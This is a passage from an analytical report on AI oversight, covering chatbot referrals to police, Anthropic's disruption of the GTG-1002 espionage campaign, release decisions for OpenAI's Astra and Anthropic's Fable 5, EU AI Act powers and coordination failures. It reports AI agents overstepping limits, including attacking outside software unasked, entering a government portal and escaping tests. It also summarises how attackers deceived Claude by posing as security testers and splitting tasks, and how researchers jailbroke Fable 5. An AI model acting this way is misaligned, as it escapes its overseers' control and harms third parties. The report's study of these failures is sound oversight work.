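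OpenAI had started revising those criteria "several months" before her letter of February 26, so at least some of the revision came before the shooting. The company seems not to have applied the revised criteria to accounts it had already banned, or it would presumably have found this one. Rechecking old bans whenever the threshold changes would be a fairly easy precaution, because reviewers have already picked out those accounts. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the AI minister's office said in September that OpenAI had since reviewed past cases and was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre. The office thought it was too early to call these measures sufficient, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing the company's practices.

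In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A developer has much firmer evidence when a user is already committing a crime with its model. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

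The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

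Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It does not name the authorities or list what it gave them. There was a strong case for closing the accounts quickly because the break-ins were under way. An intelligence agency might still have preferred to watch for longer, since the group would learn from each ban that it had been noticed.

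A 13-page report released to the public in November explains each phase of the attack and gives examples of how Claude and people split the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

The report contains no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help others detect the same attacker. A typical indicator is the internet address of a server the attacker used. A company with that address can search its records for connections to the server, even if it knows nothing else about the attack.

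Security researchers criticized Anthropic's report on the hacking campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

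Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Anthropic did not want to release them publicly.

That rebuts the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, but every organisation without such an agreement was left out. A small chemical manufacturer, for example, could not check whether it was a target Anthropic had missed. Publishing old server addresses in November would probably have done little harm. Secrecy often makes sense because attackers abandon a server once they know defenders are looking for it, but the bans had already alerted this group about two months earlier.

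Beaumont also said that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that existing security products can detect. If he is right, indicators describing the tools would have added little, and the server addresses would have been more useful.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted more details, including prompts, code samples and failures. These would help other developers recognise the same deception, but they would also help anyone who wanted to copy it. The case for sharing the prompts only privately is therefore stronger than the case for withholding the server addresses.

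Outsiders could not check the attribution to China either. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the finding. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to fake, so they are weak evidence, but Klein said he had other evidence he could not disclose.

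### Why an accurate flag produces mostly false alarms

Anthropic could confirm that break-ins had happened, but a developer may not know whether a conversation about violence comes from a killer, a novelist or a frightened teenager. As with the nuclear classifier, harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones, and the imbalance is much greater across all of a chatbot's users.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. A classifier is 99% accurate in both directions, so it flags 99% of the dangerous users and clears 99% of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 99 people. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 100,000 people. The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is:

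$$\frac{99}{99 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.001$$

If the company referred every flagged user, about 999 of every 1,000 referrals would be mistaken. This is because only one in 100,000 users is dangerous, so even a classifier that works as well as advertised flags far more harmless users than dangerous ones.

Human review helps a great deal. Suppose reviewers keep 90% of the dangerous users and clear 99% of the harmless ones:

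| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| After human review | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |

Eleven of every 12 referrals would still be about someone harmless. The real share could be higher because reviewers work from the same text as the classifier, and both might mistake convincing dark fiction for a real threat.

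Better classifiers can reduce false alarms without missing more real cases. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early testing it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Each flag was almost twice as likely to be correct ($1/0.52 \approx 1.9$). This is harder to achieve with threats, because a reviewer has to guess what a violent message will lead to, whereas an abusive image is itself the crime.

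OpenAI makes far fewer referrals than in the example. It made more than 200 between July and September 2026, or about two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The false-alarm problem is therefore mainly an argument against referring many more people, and is little help in judging whether the current referrals are justified.

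### Whether to lower the threshold

The argument for referring more users, or referring them earlier, depends on four premises:

1. Some people who later commit violence reveal the danger to a chatbot first.
2. With a lower threshold, the developer would refer more of these people.
3. The police could use the information to prevent attacks.
4. The attacks prevented would matter more than the harm to people referred by mistake.

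There is good evidence that some attackers reveal themselves. Tumbler Ridge is one example, and HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders reviewed more than 30 cases in which attackers had allegedly used AI. People who put privacy first can accept this evidence and still object that a list of attacks leaves out everyone who typed similar things and hurt nobody.

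A lower threshold would almost certainly catch more dangerous people, but with more harmless users referred for each one. Suppose that in the earlier example it raised the number of dangerous users referred from 89 to 95, and the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 5,000. About one referral in 54 would then concern a dangerous person, but only one in 668 of the additional referrals would. The second figure is the one to consider when deciding whether to lower the threshold.

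Privacy advocates can also argue that people would change what they say. Someone with violent thoughts might stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have told him where to get help, and someone with a real plan might switch to a model running on his own computer. Both effects are plausible, but neither the Tumbler Ridge case nor OpenAI's referral figures show how large they would be.

A case in Brazil shows how hard it can be to tell whether a referral prevented an attack. According to a BBC report, reprinted in Turkish as *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı*, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had discussed with ChatGPT killing his eight-year-old son. The FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, which passed the case to the state police. They arrested him three days later, on June 19, 2026, and said he had planned to kill the boy by June 20.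 Police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope, and a police chief said everything the platform had reported proved correct.

The man denies that he wanted to hurt his son. He spent 54 days in custody before his release, which the BBC attributes to delays in the investigation. Prosecutors had not charged him as of that report. Brazilian law normally treats an act as a crime only once the person has begun to carry it out, so police were checking his phone for evidence that he had taken concrete steps. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports. Without them, it is hard to tell whether he was planning a murder or playing along with a story.

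OpenAI cites this case as evidence that its referrals help disrupt violent plots. The referral may well have saved a child's life, but it may also have put a man in jail for almost two months over things he never meant to do.

That uncertainty makes it hard to weigh the attacks prevented against the harm to innocent people. Many people would accept thousands of mistaken referrals to prevent one school shooting if each led to a polite conversation with an officer, but far fewer would if they led to armed raids or 54-day detentions. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends on how the police respond, which varies between countries and which the developer does not control.

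Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, raises another objection, which applies however the police behave. The Straits Times reports that she warned against starting down a path on which AI companies might become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Police in many countries need a judge's permission to read private messages. If a company scans everyone's conversations and forwards the suspicious ones, the police get some of the same information without that permission. The objection is strong against routine referrals but much weaker against rare ones in an emergency. Doctors also promise confidentiality, but many legal systems let them break it when a patient seriously threatens someone.

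The courts may push companies to make more referrals. British Columbia's lawsuit relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later did. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Sharma notes that no court has yet applied that duty to an AI company. If one did, a company could face a huge claim for missing a killer but probably little or nothing for a mistaken referral, so its lawyers would favour calling the police. But calling the police may not be enough. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist had told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, and nobody warned the woman.

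The case for relaxing "imminent" is stronger than the case for relaxing "credible". Requiring a credible threat excludes most people who are writing fiction or joking, while requiring an imminent one mainly excludes people who are serious but have not chosen a date. The police may have more time to help those people without force. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. It no longer expects users to state a target, means and timing, though its threshold still includes both "credible" and "imminent".

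Developers can also act without involving the police. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end violent conversations, and that the company might temporarily suspend accounts and tell parents if their teenager's account was suspended, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

Another option is for companies to send reports to a specialist body, which would review them before they reached the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit that OpenAI says reviews reports before sending them to law enforcement. A similar body for threats of violence could employ trained threat assessors and check a person's name against police records before anyone visited them. It would also hold a sensitive list of people, most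 of whom had done nothing wrong, so it would need strict rules on who could see the list and when to delete names.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country, and that its announcement did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. To judge the threshold for referral, outsiders would need to know how often police found a real danger after a referral, and how many attackers had accounts that the company had flagged but not referred.

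## Who can delay, restrict or withdraw a system

A developer that finds a dangerous user can close one account. If the danger lies in the model itself, somebody has to decide whether to delay its release, limit what it can do or take it away from every customer. Many organisations have a say in that decision, but their say takes five quite different forms:

- To advise is to recommend a course of action that the decision-maker can ignore. The safety team that wants to cut off an agent's network access is advising.
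- To set conditions as a customer is to refuse to buy unless the seller agrees to certain terms. A hospital chain could insist on a way to switch the agent off.
- To demand information is to make a developer hand over documents, logs or access to the model, with a penalty for refusing.
- To forbid or withdraw is to stop a release, or to take a product off the market.
- To punish afterwards is to seek a fine or damages once something has gone wrong. This affects a release only if the developer thinks about the penalty beforehand.

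| Party | What it can do | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Advise | Company policy |
| Developer's executives and board | Release, restrict, pause or withdraw | Their control of the company, within the law and its contracts |
| CAISSI, UK AISI and the NSA | Advise developers | None over developers, who cooperate by agreement |
| CISA | Advise companies, and order civilian federal agencies to stop using a product | Federal information security law |
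| US Commerce Department | Forbid exports, including access by foreigners | Export control law |
| Pentagon | Set conditions as a customer, and exclude a supplier | Procurement law |
| European Commission | Demand information and access, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer | AI Act |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand information, and act against unfair or deceptive conduct | Consumer protection law |
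| California's attorney general | Sue for penalties | SB 53 and older state laws |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate the government's response | A charter that seems to add no powers over developers |

### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

Developers make most release decisions themselves, under policies they wrote. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest being "Critical". Under the April 2025 version, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as at release.

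On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. It paused internal work with the model wherever stricter controls were not met. On September 1 it classified Astra as its first Critical model in that field, and two days later it began releasing the model, with the full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI itself set the threshold, measured the model against it, judged its own safeguards good enough and chose the release date.

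UK AISI and Apollo Research both tested Astra before release, so outsiders could check a good deal about how the model behaved. But these tests can't show whether OpenAI's advisers agreed with one another, or how the executives weighed UK AISI's finding that Astra sometimes attacked outside software without being asked to. To check that, outsiders would need the internal recommendation and the reasons for accepting it.

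One outside official, Delaware's attorney general, has some influence over OpenAI's releases. When the company changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the attorney general obtained a commitment that a safety committee of the controlling non-profit could halt a release, even one that the company's rules would otherwise allow. However, members of OpenAI's own board exercise that power.

In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. The public learned of the decision from that report. The decision is decent evidence that a developer will sometimes delay a product at its own expense, though it shows little about what a developer would do when the danger is less obvious or a competitor is about to launch.

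### Voluntary review and the White House Accord

In May 2026, Axios reported that the White House was weighing "pre-clearance of new models", which would have given officials power to forbid a release. The president's June order instead set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CAISI's agreements with developers likewise aim at what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

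On September 29 six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls track how models behave in training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and fixes them if they don't.
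3. An outside auditor independently assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

Only the fourth layer involves authority to compel anyone, and that authority stays inside the company. Trump called the pact "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Axios' reporter summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

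The auditor's position is the weakest part of the deal. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules for auditors, but her question is still a good one because each company will hire its own auditor.

On December 3 the signatories and the White House agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before the standards they would presumably audit against are due. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "aim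 to have" meet by January 31, 2027.

The dates are still an improvement on the original page, which had none, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

The Accord may also gain some legal force indirectly, through the FTC, which has long treated companies' broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel documents and testimony from executives. If a company falsely said in public that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC would have a familiar kind of case. It would have a much harder case if an auditor had checked the controls but was reluctant to criticize the company. In either case, the FTC would act after the model was in use.

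### What the European Commission can do

On paper, the European Commission has all the powers that the American arrangement lacks. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and work as a series of steps.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to produce documents and other information. It must state the request's purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. An implementing regulation that came into force on August 10 covers the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts and the developer's right to respond before a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

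The Commission can then request that the developer comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act's word is "request", but a developer that refuses faces a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

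The Commission began with the mildest step, sending its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but this must be a few days late, because Borak (2026) reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

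Requests about the summer's break-ins came next, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as the first real test of the act. On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the office asked because the Commission still lacked an overall picture despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

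A regulator can compel a company to disclose only what the company knows. OpenAI took weeks to discover that one of its agents had entered an Australian government portal. If a regulator had asked about it during those weeks, OpenAI could have answered honestly without revealing the entry.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers.

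A Commission official has said that under the act's exemption for research and testing, the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court disputes over the act. Oddly, under this interpretation the act's rules on preventing escapes would apply to a developer only after an escape. Bloomberg's sources offered a stronger theory, that the incidents may show a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

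The Commission's power to recall a model also would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A recall takes a model off the European market, and the prototype was never on any market. To stop an agent running on the developer's own servers in California, the Commission would have to rely on its power to demand that the developer reduce the risk, backed by the fine.

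Staffing also limits what the AI Office can do. Before its new powers took effect, Virkkunen said that about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to depend on what developers report, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

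### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commission did not yet have its powers when the US government used a law written for another purpose to take a popular model off the market.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. On June 12 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern.

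The directive was an export control. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the government did not need any special power over AI. The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

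The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit. If so, the technique gave attackers no capability that they couldn't already get from other models.

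Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the danger down. The government published no evidence that would let an outsider compare the two views. It may have had other information, or it may have thought that a model with such unusual hacking abilities required it to act before finishing its analysis. Acting early would be defensible, since officials can restore a suspended model in two weeks but cannot undo a break-in.

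Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also reports that government testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had been the reason for the suspension, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on June 27 that other agencies had found Fable 5 safe to bring back, but that the Pentagon and the NSA "still have to give Fable 5 the green light". Neither has any published legal power to license a commercial model. The Commerce Department does control exports, and it lifted its export controls on the model on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Customers regained access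 on July 1.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because the president had signed an order for voluntary review less than a month earlier. Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks promptly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had just lost its main product for 18 days, so these commitments were not voluntary in quite the usual sense.

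The government also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The press has not reported any order requiring this.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that companies and officials could agree on how severe a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it.

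On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the scale for added ability and fairly low for breadth. But Anthropic also described it as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws, which sounds easy to do and not very hard to think of. The total would depend on how the scale weighs a trivial gain that anyone can get. Somebody would still have to decide what score justifies taking a product away from its users, and a scale can't determine who that should be.

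### The Pentagon as a customer

Customers usually ask for more safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a customer who wanted fewer.

The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025. That September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises, the company agreed to drop all but its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

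The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk goes further than an ordinary customer's decision to buy elsewhere over terms it dislikes, because it also controls what the department's other suppliers can use. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the rest of the federal government can still use Anthropic's products, so the designation is narrower than a ban.

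Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them, finding that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security functions that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. He considered the company's motives irrelevant because the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

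The majority's concern about reliability was fair, because an army that plans an operation around software needs to know that the supplier can't make it refuse halfway through. But the majority's reasoning is broad, because every safeguard is a restriction that a developer builds into a model to stop it from doing certain things, and a court that ignores motive has trouble telling a safeguard from sabotage. Anthropic argues that the ruling could extend a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor. If the ruling stands, developers that hope to sell to the Pentagon have a reason to build few safeguards, or at least to make them easy to remove.

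On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, and the full court had not announced a decision when he wrote.

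The dispute also gave people reason to doubt the Pentagon's impartiality on Fable 5. In June, officials who were removing Claude from their own systems had a say in whether everyone else could regain access to the model. There is no public evidence that this affected the suspension, and Axios reported that Lutnick and the treasury secretary had helped calm the dispute. Published criteria for the decision would have made suspicions of bias easier to dismiss.

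### Which government tests first

Governments can also compete to test a model first, before anyone has banned it. City AM, a London business newspaper, reported that the United States had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. If the report is right, this was a request and not an order, and the companies were free to refuse it in the same sense that OpenAI was over GPT-5.6.

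The time before a release is short, so the agency that tests second may have little of it left. Suppose a developer allows three weeks for outside testing and the American agencies take two and a half. UK AISI would have three or four days, and a finding on the last day would reach executives after they had scheduled the launch. The United States has a reasonable claim to go first, since the developers are American and some of the work is classified. But the change would make the better-funded tester go second. Letting both test at the same time would require some extra staff and computing from the developer.

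The British government could not insist on an earlier turn, just as it could not insist on testing Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic withheld it.

### Whether the tester should also enforce

All these cases bear on the old question in safety regulation of whether the people who examine a product should also have the power to ban it.

A common argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies are more open with people who cannot punish them. Access to Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 partly fits this argument. UK AISI had tested the model directly. The European Commission, which was about to gain the power to fine, had held "four to five meetings" with the company but had no access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic did offer the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA,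 which does not enforce the AI Act.

But Anthropic may have preferred technical specialists it already knew, and that same month OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

A better argument for separation is that it makes an honest account of a failure more likely. If the office that tested a model also cleared it for release, its staff have a reason to find that nobody could have foreseen a later failure. Congress separated American air accident investigators from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s largely so that they could criticise the government's own regulators. The investigators' agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, can still only recommend changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration can order airlines and aircraft makers to make them.

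However, a developer can ignore a tester that has no powers. UK AISI found a serious problem with Astra before release, and OpenAI released the model anyway, but the company published some of the results, added protections and gave its reasons. That is closer to overruling a tester than to ignoring one. The rest of the government can also ignore a tester. In the case of Fable 5, CAISI had a favourable view of the safeguards, but the model stayed off the market until more influential agencies were satisfied.

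Combining evaluation and enforcement in one office would solve this problem only if the office had enough skilled people, and developers might be less open with evaluators who could restrict their systems. Article 92 of the AI Act offers a partial solution by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a system while keeping the decision for itself. US aviation offers another. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot ground an aircraft, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing to each of its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

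A similar duty would suit CAISSI and UK AISI, except that developers would have to answer the testers' objections before launch for the answers to be of much use. Ninety days is soon enough for aircraft that have been flying for years, but OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after it classed the model as Critical.

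## Why willing organisations still fail to coordinate

After the Medicare breach, OpenAI meant to warn the Australian government and the government wanted the warning, yet the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach days late. Nobody refused to cooperate, and more legal authority would not obviously have helped. Researchers who have studied similar failures in car design, the space programme and intelligence work offer at least three explanations. The remedy depends on which explanation applies, since a shared glossary won't help two organisations that understand each other but want different things.

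### Three explanations

Paul Carlile, an organisational researcher who had studied design teams at a car maker, argued in 2004 that knowledge fails to pass between groups for different reasons, each with its own remedy. If the groups lack a common language, they can agree on words and formats. If they interpret the same words differently, someone has to translate, preferably someone who has worked in both groups. If their interests conflict, further explanation won't help and they have to bargain. For example, a stylist may want a low bonnet while an engineer needs room for a bigger engine, so one of them will have to give up some work.

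Carlile also warned that groups facing something new tend to reuse the vocabulary that worked before, even when words are no longer the obstacle. A British researcher puzzled by the American use of "super intelligence" only needs a definition. But when a tester wants two more weeks and an executive has a launch date, they need to reach a deal or have someone who can decide between them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and engineers had recorded and discussed the damage. In her 1996 book, Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way dividing work can hide a danger even when nobody conceals it. Each team saw only its own part, and reports got shorter as they went up the hierarchy,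 so senior managers received conclusions without many of the doubts behind them. The safety staff who should have caught the problem depended on the engineers for information.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, when staff who responded to an alarm knew about the agents' message board but the leaders responsible for incident response did not. Sending someone from outside the team to read the original logs might have fixed that, though punishing liars would not have.

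Organisations that understand each other can still fail to coordinate because of a collective-action problem. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in 1965, arguing that people with a common interest may still fail to pay for it because each does better if the others pay. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million a year on a round-the-clock desk that warns outsiders about its agents. The desk would prevent $40 million of damage, but only $4 million of that would have fallen on the developer. The developer would lose $6 million by opening the desk, although everyone together would gain $30 million. To change the developer's decision, somebody has to share the cost, require it to open the desk or make it liable for more of the damage.

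### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's staff, who act for the agency while remaining on the company's payroll. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them.

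Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and counter it within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off several other alerts, so the crews had to work out which warnings mattered, a task the simulator tests had not included.

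The US House transportation committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

Much of the case fits Vaughan's account. Late in development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities also found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents it submitted.

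But structural secrecy explains only part of the affair. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS out of discussions about training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2021 the company admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. This was a conflict of interests in Carlile's sense, so clearer documents would not have resolved it.

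The collective-action account fits the Boeing crashes less well. They cost the company more than $20 billion, so it would have been one of those to gain most from better testing. Boeing seems to have misjudged its own risk more than it tried to leave the cost of safety to others.

Boeing's untested assumption about pilots has a fairly close parallel in AI. A developer may count on a person to reject an agent's dangerous request, but if that person approves 200 requests a day, somebody should test how often they notice a dangerous one. Delegated certification is a much weaker parallel. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, and Congress could tell it to delegate less, but CAISI has no such power to take back because no agency licenses American models.

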